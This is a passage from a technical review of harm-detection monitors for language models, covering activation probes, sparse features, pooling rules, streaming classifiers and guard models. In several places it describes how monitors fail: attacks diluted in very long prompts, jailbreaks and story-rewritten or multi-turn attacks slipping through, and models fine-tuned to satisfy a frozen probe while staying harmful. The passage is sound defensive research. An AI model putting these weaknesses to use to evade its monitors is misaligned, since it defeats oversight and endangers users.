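Fomin's experiment is less favourable to nonlinear probes. It compares three classifiers on prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out each of 17 datasets in turn (the LODO test). Two of them, a linear probe and a neural probe, read the same vector from the last layer. The third is a linear classifier on sparse-autoencoder features computed from a slightly earlier layer.

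| Probe | Pooled AUC | Accuracy over all texts | Average of the datasets' accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.912 | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Neural | 0.841 | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| Sparse features | 0.838 | 74.5% | 76.4% |

The neural probe had a much lower AUC than the linear probe but was nearly as accurate overall. It was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets, equally accurate on two and less accurate on four. Its accuracy gains included 6.5 points on Jayavibhav, 6.3 on AdvBench and 5.0 on Mosscap.

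The overall loss comes from LLMail, the collection of malicious emails, where recall fell from 71.4% to 45.8%. Without that dataset, the neural probe would have been ahead by about 0.7 points. Linear probes' recall on LLMail also ranged from 24% to 84% depending on which layer and token they read, so this one result is weak evidence about nonlinearity.

#### Why AUC fell so much further

Accuracy and AUC can differ widely because accuracy only counts errors, while AUC also depends on how far out of order the scores are. A monitor with 70% recall and a 7% false-positive rate on this collection would be about 82% accurate, but its AUC could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.98. It would be 0.98 if the missed attacks scored just below the threshold and the false alarms just above it, and 0.65 if the missed attacks scored below every harmless text and the false alarms above every attack.

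The neural probe may therefore have made more confident mistakes. It missed about 2,560 more LLMail attacks than the linear probe, a difference equal to 5.2% of all harmful texts in the collection. If those attacks went from scoring above nearly all harmless texts to scoring below nearly all of them, AUC would fall by about 0.05, most of the actual drop of 0.071. In that case, lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also flag most harmless texts.

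The other possibility is that much of the drop comes from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which may use different scales. In this invented example, there are two left-out datasets, A and B, each half harmful and half harmless:

| Scores and results | Similar scales | Different scales |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts in A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Harmful texts in A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harmless texts in B | 0.10 | 0.30 |
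| Harmful texts in B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| AUC within each dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pooled AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Only the score of the harmless texts in B differs between the two columns. Every decision and the ranking within each dataset stay the same, but pooled AUC falls by a quarter because the harmful texts in A now score below the harmless texts in B.

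Neural probes are more likely to suffer from this than linear ones, because their random starting weights can also change the scale from one training run to the next. Even the linear probe's scores weren't fully comparable between datasets, as the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 for Jayavibhav. (BIPIA is 95% harmful, which favours a low threshold anyway, but Deepset is only 37% harmful.)

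Calculating the neural probe's AUC within each mixed dataset would help to separate these two explanations. Until someone does so, the drop from 0.912 to 0.841 is weak evidence that the neural probe had learned less about harm. The confidence intervals are only a few thousandths wide, but they measure only the uncertainty from sampling texts. A different choice of datasets or training runs could change the result by much more.

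#### A barely tuned opponent

Fomin trained the neural probe in only one configuration, for 20 passes over the data, whereas Oldfield and colleagues tried 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and dropout for each neural probe. Fomin deliberately chose standard classifiers because the study was about evaluating probes, not designing them. The study shows what happens when a developer adds a neural probe with ordinary settings, but a carefully regularised one might transfer better.

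Simplifying the classifier didn't improve transfer either. Fomin also tested a method that fits no weights and compares how far a text's activation is from the typical harmful and harmless activations. Its accuracy was 76.0%, 5.8 points below the linear probe's.

### Sparse features

A probe built on sparse features might generalise better to new data, because starting from ready-made concepts might make it less likely to learn quirks of the training set.

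On Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder probe's accuracy was 7.3 points below the linear probe's. BIPIA, a set of malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, accounts for 5.3 of those points. The autoencoder probe was 26.1% accurate on BIPIA, compared with 63.1% for the linear probe. The two probes used different layers, but that doesn't explain the gap, because a linear probe on raw activations from the autoencoder's layer was 82.3% accurate overall.

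The order reversed on Gemma-3-27B, where sparse features gave an accuracy of 76.2% and raw activations 68.3%. Fomin concludes that the advantage of raw activations is specific to the model. That may be right, but some of the advantage of sparse features on Gemma could disappear with a better threshold. The linear probe's accuracy was 13.5 points lower on Gemma than on Llama, yet its pooled AUC was slightly higher, at 0.920. It seems to have ranked the texts well but given them scores that didn't suit a threshold of 0.5.

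The gap was smaller in a partial run on Llama-3.3-70B, where probes on layer 50 reached 83.0% accuracy with raw activations and 81.2% with sparse features. The two probes differed much more on individual datasets, and neither was consistently better. On InjecAgent, which contains prompt injections in tool outputs, the sparse-feature probe caught every attack and the raw-activation probe caught 28.7%. On BIPIA, the raw-activation probe was ahead by 10 points.

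#### A test on 113 tasks

A much broader comparison suggests that sparse features rarely help. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. The tasks range from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar but do not test harm detection. All the main probes read the last token. The sparse probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

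The researchers simulated a developer who picks whichever method has the best validation AUC. The ordinary choices included logistic regression (a linear probe), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a neural probe. With sparse-feature probes added to the list, the developer would have picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average AUC on the test sets would have fallen slightly. Sparse features beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks.

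Kantamneni and colleagues then made the training data worse, because a good set of ready-made concepts should help most when the labels contain little information. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and randomly flipped up to half of the labels. Sparse features did not meaningfully improve results on average in any setting.

One test on a grammar dataset did favour the simplest classifier. Three language models relabelled 1,000 of its sentences, and their majority label differed from the original for a quarter of them. On these disputed sentences, a classifier with a single sparse feature matched the new labels most often, followed by a probe with 128 features and then by logistic regression. The single-feature classifier may have had too little capacity to reproduce the labelling mistakes. But all three classifiers had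 about the same accuracy over all sentences, so it must have made more mistakes on the rest.

#### Why the concepts did not transfer

To study distribution shift, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on changed versions of eight tasks. They changed the language in three tasks, altered names or substituted cartoon characters in another three, and used existing harder versions of two language tests. The sparse-feature probes often transferred worse than logistic regression.

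The researchers first suspected that the probes relied on shortcuts. For three tasks, they had a language model rank eight features by relevance, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of the tasks, far less than the probes had lost.

The larger problem was that relevant features could be too narrow. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A person reading the feature's description would have thought it was exactly the right concept. A harm probe could fail in the same way if, say, its feature for weapons responded only to English.

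In one comparison, most of the apparent advantage of sparse features came from using more of the text. When the sparse probes could use every token and the ordinary probes only the last one, the sparse probes won on 19.6% of 60 tasks. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token, through learned weights.

### When training changes the monitored model

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* changes the model that produces the activations, whereas the experiments so far change the texts. Its probes score responses, not prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed to produce responses that the probes would score as harmless. The paper mainly compares a linear probe with a nonlinear one that has 16 hyperplanes. Before fine-tuning, both separated harmful from harmless responses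 about equally well.

When the researchers kept the probe frozen during fine-tuning, the models learned to satisfy it almost completely but still gave harmful answers. Their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 with both the linear and the nonlinear probe.

The paper shows that the linear probe failed because the activations for harmful and harmless responses shifted together in the direction that lowers the score, until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary. A new linear boundary could still separate the two groups. New linear probes trained on the fine-tuned models had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. The nonlinear probe also failed despite its extra capacity, and on the models trained against it, new linear probes had AUCs at most 0.04 lower than on the original models.

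Probes that the researchers kept updating during fine-tuning did change the models' behaviour, and more complex probes sometimes worked better than simpler ones. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and to 0.70 with 16 hyperplanes on nonlinear features. But 16 hyperplanes on the raw activations did best, at 0.75, so the benefit didn't depend on nonlinear features. For harmfulness on Mistral, results were similar with 1 to 64 hyperplanes, and a single linear probe did about as well.

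These scores measure how useful a probe is for training a model, not how well it detects new attacks. During training, the optimiser could also change the model's weights to get the desired output from the frozen probes. An ordinary user can't change the weights, and routine model updates aren't designed to change the probes' output.

### How much depends on nonlinearity

These experiments don't show that either linear or nonlinear probes consistently transfer better. The well-tuned polynomial probe transferred better than the linear probe in its one cross-dataset test, and the neural probe with the poor pooled AUC was more accurate than the linear probe on most of the left-out datasets. But the polynomial probe's lead on WildGuardMix's test set averaged less than a point, and the frozen sparse features were usually a disadvantage.

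The training data probably matter far more than whether the probe is linear. Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe, trained on WildGuardMix, caught 99% of its HarmBench requests, while Fomin's, trained on a mixture of other datasets, caught 42.8%. The studies also used different models, ways of combining tokens and selections from HarmBench, so the 56-point gap can't be attributed to the data alone. Still, switching from a linear to a polynomial or neural probe changed recall on HarmBench by no more than two points in either study.

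Differences in training data might also explain why the two studies disagree about capacity. In Fomin's collection, the source of a text usually predicts its label, and a flexible probe can combine clues about the source in more ways. WildGuardMix may contain fewer such clues, so a probe trained on it might use more of its extra capacity to recognise harm. Testing this guess would require training the same well-tuned probes on both collections.

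Neither comparison shows which probe a developer should prefer when false alarms must be very rare. Pooled AUC averages over all thresholds, and the accuracy and F1 figures use a threshold of 0.5, where the linear probes wrongly flagged between 7% and 33% of harmless texts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the result would depend on the few harmless texts with the highest scores, so a probe that makes confident mistakes could do badly even if its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is excellent.

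## Pooling over long prompts and streamed responses

The comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes gave each probe one activation vector per text. A long prompt has a vector for every token, sometimes close to a million, so the probe needs a pooling rule to combine them into one score. This rule can matter more than the form of the classifier. The linear probe of Kramár and colleagues that missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts averaged its token scores. With the same training, it missed less than 2% when it used the maximum of a moving average instead.

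### Five pooling rules

Let n be the number of tokens and sⱼ = w·hⱼ the score that a linear probe gives to token j. The simplest rule is the mean:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

For a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the activation vectors first and then scoring the average.

The second rule keeps an exponential moving average of the scores and takes the highest value it reaches anywhere in the text:

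E₀ = 0, Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁, S = max over j of Eⱼ

With α = 0.5, the latest token has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. The developer trains the weights w with ordinary mean pooling and switches to the moving average afterwards.

Attention pooling learns how much each token should count. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a small neural network first converts hⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. A head, which consists of two learned lists of weights, q and v, then computes

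S = a₁(v·y₁) + … + aₙ(v·yₙ), with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / [exp(q·y₁) + … + exp(q·yₙ)]

Here v·yⱼ is the token's score and aⱼ is its share of the total weight. A probe with several heads adds up their results.

The researchers propose two alternatives for long texts. One is a hard maximum for each head, which they call MultiMax. With H heads,

S = max over j of (v₁·yⱼ) + … + max over j of (v_H·yⱼ)

The other computes an attention-weighted mean inside a window of 10 tokens, slides the window through the text and takes the highest result. For a single head,

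mₜ = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ), summing over j from t − 9 to t

S = max over t of mₜ

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Harmless tokens score −2, and a harmful passage is 10 consecutive tokens that each score 6. The attention weight exp(q·y) is 1 for a harmless token and about 148 for a harmful one. The monitor flags any text that scores above 0. The text in the last column is harmless, but one stray token scores 6 and has an attention weight of 1.

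| Pooling rule | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Same passage in 900,000 tokens | Stray token in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.92 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 5.99 | 5.99 | 2.00 |
| Attention | 2.80 | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Hard maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Rolling attention, then maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | −1.20 |

Mean pooling fails to detect the harmful passage in both texts. Attention pooling detects it among 1,000 tokens but not among 900,000, where the harmless tokens outweigh the 10 harmful ones even though each harmful token counts 148 times as much. The rolling rule avoids this problem by weighing each token only against its neighbours. It also lets through the text with the stray token, but only because that token has an ordinary attention weight. A weight of 148 would raise the rolling score to 5.54.

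### Why a maximum raises more false alarms in long texts

A mean becomes steadier as a text gets longer, whereas a maximum can only rise. If each harmless token has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the text is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens, 1% for 10,000 and about 59% for 900,000. To keep false alarms at 1% for the longest texts, the developer would have to raise the threshold until only about one harmless token in 90 million exceeded it, and the monitor would then miss more of the subtler attacks.

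Neighbouring tokens share a context and tend to have similar scores, so a text of 900,000 tokens has fewer separate chances of a false alarm than the formula, which treats tokens as independent, assumes. The risk still grows with length, and a developer who sets the threshold on short texts won't see the increase.

### The test on cyberattack prompts

Kramár and colleagues' probes screen only prompts, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 prompts, none of them long, and no prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

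The ordinary harmless prompts used for training also came from a different Google product than those used for validation and testing. Validation used only prompts unrelated to coding, while the test used only coding prompts. The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts, so neither the weights nor the thresholds were fitted to long ones.

They made long harmless prompts by taking a coding request and having Gemini recall related code repositories to place before or after it. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. They also removed the 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks built on requests that appeared in the training data.

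The table also includes known jailbreaks, which are short attacks altered with publicly available techniques. The overall error is a weighted average over all nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 70.48% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
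| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 2.95% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 2.40% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Hard maximum, 10 heads | 0.4% | 5.17% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 7.61% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention, 10 heads | 3.03% | 2.41% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads | 5.19% | 3.62% | 1.0% | 2.74% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 3.33% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

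The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of pooling, because both probes are linear and were trained the same way. The linear probe could evidently recognise most of the long attacks and most of the jailbreaks, but taking the mean hid them. However, the moving average flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts. It also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8.20% for the mean.

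The same thing happens with attention pooling. A probe trained with attention and tested with a hard maximum in its place missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts. When tested with attention as well, the probe flagged none of those prompts but missed most of the attacks.

The mean-pooled linear probe may understate how well linear probes can perform. On a set of ordinary classification tasks, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUC of about 0.81, compared with roughly 0.95 for an earlier logistic regression. They attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes. Poor training can't explain the 99% figure on long attacks, though, because the moving average did well with weights trained the same way.

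#### When extra heads hurt

Doubling the number of heads adds capacity, but with hard-maximum training it also raised the false-positive rate on long harmless prompts from 7.76% to 82.14%. On short harmless prompts the rate rose only from 0.3% to 1.12%, so testing on short text alone would have largely missed the problem.

The cause is probably that every head takes its own maximum over the whole text, rather than ordinary overfitting. Suppose the token scores in each head are independent and follow a bell curve. The highest score is then on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 4.8 in one of 900,000. The extra length therefore adds about 1.6 standard deviations per head, or 16 in total with 10 heads and 32 with 20. Doubling the heads doubles this shift but increases the random variation between texts of the same length by a factor of only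 about 1.4. A threshold set comfortably above the scores of short texts can therefore be far below the scores of long ones. Real heads are correlated, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Part of the jump may also come from where the threshold happened to fall. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with less weight on missed attacks, which led to stricter thresholds, and the false-positive rate rose from 3.33% to 23.40%. Hard-maximum probes also varied a lot between training runs. The harm from extra heads appears under both weightings, but its size is uncertain.

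With rolling attention, 20 heads did about as well as 10, with overall errors of 2.74% and 2.64%. When the researchers replaced the rolling rule with a hard maximum for the test, the difference returned: the 20-head probe flagged 6.53% of long harmless prompts and the 10-head probe 1.85%. So the same added capacity can make little difference or greatly increase false positives, depending on the pooling rule.

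#### Paying for long training texts

A developer can also keep plain attention and train the probe on long prompts. When the researchers did this, the probe caught almost all the long attacks and had the lowest overall error of any probe, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations of prompts with up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out.

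Rolling attention and a probe designed by AlphaEvolve both came close without any long training texts. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a variant of the hard maximum, with an overall error of 2.53%. The scores that guided the search included results on long prompts, so the probe's result isn't quite a test of transfer to unseen lengths.

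The differences between the best probes are too small to rank them. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, rolling attention beat the AlphaEvolve probe 51% of the time. The test of long attacks was also fairly small. Nearly all the published miss rates are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that it contained 231 attacks and that rolling attention's 3.03% miss rate represents seven misses.

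Rolling attention mainly solved the problem of length. It still missed 26.25% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It also had no advantage on ordinary classification tasks, where the training and test data were alike. Its median AUC on these was 0.979, compared with 0.983 for plain attention.

### Other tests of pooling

Anthropic found a similar weakness in mean pooling. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They tested on dangerous questions that had been altered, sometimes in ways not used in training, and on about 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. They compared the probes with separate fine-tuned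 classifiers of several sizes, using AUC restricted to false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which needs about 0.6% of the monitored model's compute. The moving-average probe's performance fell between that of classifiers that need 2% and 9%. A third probe did about as well. It adds a question to the end of the prompt asking whether the prompt is harmful, then reads only the last token. The researchers estimate that processing this question adds roughly 3% to the monitored model's compute.

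A probe trained on the average activations of whole prompts can give extreme scores to individual tokens, because activations vary much more from token to token than between those averages. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used an L2 penalty 100 times as strong for these probes as for the ones that read the last token.

In the same experiments, the researchers also tested a more expressive classifier, made by retraining a copy of the monitored model's last layer. It performed about as well as a separate model needing 25% of the monitored model's compute. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further improvement. The retrained layers fitted the familiar data less well than separate classifiers with the same test performance, so a developer choosing by validation loss would have rejected them. The experiments did not test attackers who knew about the classifiers. Cunningham,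 Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse against such attackers, partly because probes are built into the model under attack.

Pooling rules can rank quite differently on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) studied probes on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading the last token gave a mean AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for taking the maximum over tokens and 0.853 for averaging all tokens. Averaging only the response tokens gave 0.932, so much of the mean's disadvantage came from including the prompt.

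Taking the maximum score can also fail because the probe wasn't trained for it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes for concepts such as sentiment and truthfulness at the last token, then used them to score every token. Taking the maximum reduced AUC in all six cases, by up to 0.10. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which concerns false statements in responses rather than harm, classifiers with maximum pooling beat otherwise similar ones with mean pooling on all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain was only 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUC.

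### Screening a response while the model writes it

A monitor that waits for the end of a response can pool over all of it, but by then the user may have read the harmful part. A streaming monitor gives a verdict after each token or small batch of tokens and stops the response at the first flag. Stopping at the first flag is equivalent to taking a maximum over time, so a longer response has more chances of a false alarm, whatever rule produces each verdict.

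Most of the pooling rules are cheap to update as new tokens arrive. Attention may look like an exception, since each new token changes the share of every earlier one, but Kramár and colleagues derive a simple update. If A is a head's current weighted average and Z the sum of the attention weights including the new token's, then

new A = A + β(v·y − A), with β = exp(q·y) / Z

where y belongs to the new token. The monitor stores only two numbers per head. The formula also shows how dilution develops during a response, because Z keeps growing and each new token changes the average less.

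#### Where the labels for single tokens come from

Training a streaming monitor is harder because the labels usually describe whole exchanges. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every token takes the label of its exchange, the shared paragraph is labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. Ordinary training then pushes its score towards 0.5, even though it is harmless.

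One solution is to label individual tokens. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) compares several ways to do this. One checks how likely each word is under a safety-trained model against how likely it is under an uncensored one, and another has a language model delete words until the response is harmless. The method that worked best in a preliminary test was a much cruder rule that labels all the content words in a harmful response as harmful and leaves out function words such as "the" and "of". *Predict, Don't React* (2026) avoids the problem by training a monitor to forecast from the text so far whether the response will become harmful, which doesn't require identifying exactly where the harm begins.

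In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues keep the labels for whole exchanges and change the training loss. They first average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens:

s̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

They then compute the usual loss at every position, using the label of the whole exchange, and add up the losses with the weights

wₜ = exp(s̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(s̄ᵤ/τ)

where u runs over all positions and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

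If the shared paragraph scores −4 and the dangerous instructions score 4, a position in the paragraph has about 1/3,000 of the weight of a position in the instructions. The probe can therefore score the paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even in the harmful exchange. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalises it heavily. This matches how the monitor works in use, where one flag is enough to stop a response.

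Averaging reduces the effect of isolated spikes. If one token in a 16-token window scores 12 and the other 15 each score −4, the average is only −3. In use, the researchers replace this average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

#### How well the streaming probe worked

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a model. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The probe used activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

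About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a small fine-tuned classifier and almost as well as one about three times as large, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The true figure may be higher, because an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the Haiku classifier did.

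The probe did worst when trained with neither averaging nor weighting, better with one of them and best with both. A window of around 16 tokens worked best. Training directly on the highest score so far resembles actual use more closely but gave weaker results. The researchers suggest this is because training then adjusts the probe using only one position per exchange, which can make it hard to optimise.

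Using fewer layers consistently made the probe worse. A probe on all layers has many more weights than a probe on one, but it also receives more information, so this comparison can't separate how much each helped against attackers who were absent from the training data. Using more than about a quarter of the training exchanges didn't improve the probe further. The attacks were recorded, not attempts to defeat this particular probe, but a system that combined a similar probe with a fine-tuned classifier later faced about 198,000 live attempts, which revealed one serious vulnerability.

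#### False alarms on expert conversations

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that the weighted loss may make a probe depend too much on a few striking words. Their argument concerns exchanges on biology and chemistry, where harmless experts use the same terms as attackers. They note that false alarms persisted even though Anthropic had trained on plenty of harmless scientific text, and conclude that the pooling is partly at fault.

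Their probe keeps the 16-token windows but averages the 8 highest window scores during training. A second term in the loss penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges. They leave it out for harmful ones, where the evidence may be in several separate places. They report a 35.55% gain in recall over strong streaming probes at a 1% false-positive rate.

Averaging the top 8 windows doesn't require 8 separate pieces of evidence, because the windows overlap and a single token belongs to 16 of them. In the example where one token scores 12 and its neighbours score −4, all 16 windows containing it score −3, so the average of the top 8 equals the maximum. The improvement may instead come from the penalty on uneven scores, or from spreading each training step over more tokens.

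The gains also depended on the data. On a version of AUC that emphasises low false-positive rates, the new probe beat Cunningham and colleagues' probe by 1.6 to 7.9 points on chemical-weapons exchanges, depending on the monitored model. On general high-stakes conversations, the gain was 0.3 to 1.1 points, and some probes that read the whole text before deciding did slightly better. Those conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons exchanges. He and colleagues think the shorter texts gave a streaming probe less sustained evidence to use, and they suggest looser definitions of what counts as high-stakes as another possible reason.

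## Guard models and general language models as judges

A guard model or a prompted judge processes the whole text and weighs its parts internally, so the developer doesn't have to choose a pooling rule. It also has thousands of times as many parameters as most probes. If high capacity alone made classifiers generalise badly, these models should do very badly on new attacks.

But comparing models by their number of parameters mixes up the effects of capacity, knowledge and fine-tuning. A larger model has more capacity, which might make transfer worse. It has usually also learned more from pretraining, such as what a slang word means or how to read Welsh, which should make transfer better. If it is a guard model, its developer has also fine-tuned it on one collection of examples with one definition of harm. This may have taught it shortcuts, but the effect depends on the examples. Comparisons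 between models are most useful when they hold at least one of these three factors fixed.

### A test on newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, but not on responses. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. The first two columns of the table give the reported accuracy for four of the models, and the last two give recall, calculated from the paper's totals. Recall on the new prompts is a range because it depends on how many of the 10 harmless prompts among them the model passed.

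| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

With only 145 new prompts, the 95% margin of error for Qwen3Guard's 33.8% is

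1.96 × √(0.338 × 0.662 / 145) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 42%. The formula treats the prompts as independent, but 75 of them belong to just two categories, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. It is still far too small to explain a fall of 57 points. Granite's gap of 6.5 points has a margin of about 9, so Granite may have had no gap at all.

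Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the mix of harmless and harmful prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B passes 97% of harmless prompts and catches few harmful ones, so its accuracy would drop on the new set even if it detected the new attacks as well as the public ones. The difference in mix accounts for nearly all of its 26-point gap, about a third of Nemotron's and none of Qwen3Guard's.

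A small generalisation gap doesn't show that a guard model works well, since a monitor that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Young argues that developers should judge guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best on this measure, but Granite blocked only half of the harmful prompts. It explicitly allowed just 12.5% of them, so it presumably gave no readable verdict on most of the rest. In 11.1% of its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and Nemotron did so in 13.6%. Fine-tuning evidently hadn't stopped them from behaving like chat assistants. A probe can't fail in this way because it only produces a score.

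### Overfitting, contamination or harder prompts

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard overfitted to the public benchmarks, or that its training data contained some of the test prompts (contamination). The two are hard to tell apart without access to the training data. A third possibility is that the new prompts are harder.

Public benchmark prompts tend to be openly harmful requests, while most of the paper's new prompts look like ordinary professional requests. One is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a guard model could reasonably let through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but the developers of the guard models may have used a different definition of harm.

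Results within the public collections also suggest that the kind of prompt matters a lot. The guard models' average error rate ranged from 9% to 28% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a benchmark of mostly direct requests, but was 55% and 57% on two public collections of jailbreaks. Being available for training didn't make these jailbreaks easy to classify, even though one of the collections dates from 2022–2023.

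Harder prompts can't fully explain Qwen3Guard's results, though. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, a larger relative of the Granite model in the table, was 6 points behind it on the public prompts and 13 points ahead on the new ones, although the two passed similar shares of harmless prompts (88% and 91%). That 13-point lead is slightly more than sampling error would normally produce. Qwen3Guard in particular seems suited to public benchmarks, perhaps because of contamination, a style of prompt it had learned or its developers' definition of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* claims the best results on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks, which fits any of these explanations.

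Qwen3Guard had the largest drop on new prompts, yet its accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8% when Young tried seven prompt templates. Young takes this stability as a sign of real understanding, but it is weak evidence, because changing the instruction around a familiar request is a much milder test than changing the request itself.

Separating these explanations would require new prompts that match the public ones in topic, directness and difficulty. If a guard model still did much worse on the new prompts, contamination or overfitting would be the likely cause.

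### Sizes within one family

Young reports that smaller guard models beat larger ones from the same family, and suggests that small models may generalise better because they overfit less. ShieldGemma-2B had an overall accuracy of 62.4%, compared with 54.7% for ShieldGemma-9B. But the smaller model led only on the public prompts, by 66.2% to 57.5%. On the new prompts, the larger model was slightly ahead, by 29.7% to 27.6%. If the larger model had memorised public benchmarks, it should have done better than the smaller one on the public prompts and worse on the new ones.

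The choice of template could also explain the difference. Changing it moved ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy by as much as 20.7 points, far more than the accuracy gap between the two model sizes.

LlamaGuard-3-1B also beat LlamaGuard-3-8B, by 59.9% to 48.4%, but they operated at very different thresholds. The small model flagged 36% of harmless prompts, and the large one only 3%. A model that flags so much will do well on a test where most prompts are harmful. Without scores for each prompt, we can't tell which model would be better at the same false-positive rate.

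*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a competing guard model, gives a better comparison of sizes because it reports the same tests for three sizes of Qwen3Guard. Three of the test sets have "Robust" in their names, and the last apparently consists of responses. In the rows for those three sets, the first figure is the share of harmful texts missed and the second is the false-positive rate.

| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
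|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts (F1) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Robust-clean | 14%, 7% | 9%, 4% | 8%, 3% |
| Robust-in | 21%, 12% | 18%, 4% | 15%, 5% |
| Robust-out | 39%, 1% | 33%, 1% | 26%, 0% |

Model size made almost no difference on the familiar public benchmark. On each of the other sets, the 8-billion-parameter model missed fewer harmful texts and raised fewer false alarms than the smallest model, so a different threshold can't explain its lead. These models belong to one family and share a fine-tuning method, so they differ mainly in capacity and pretraining. Extra capacity may still do some harm, but if so, the benefit of better pretraining outweighed it here.

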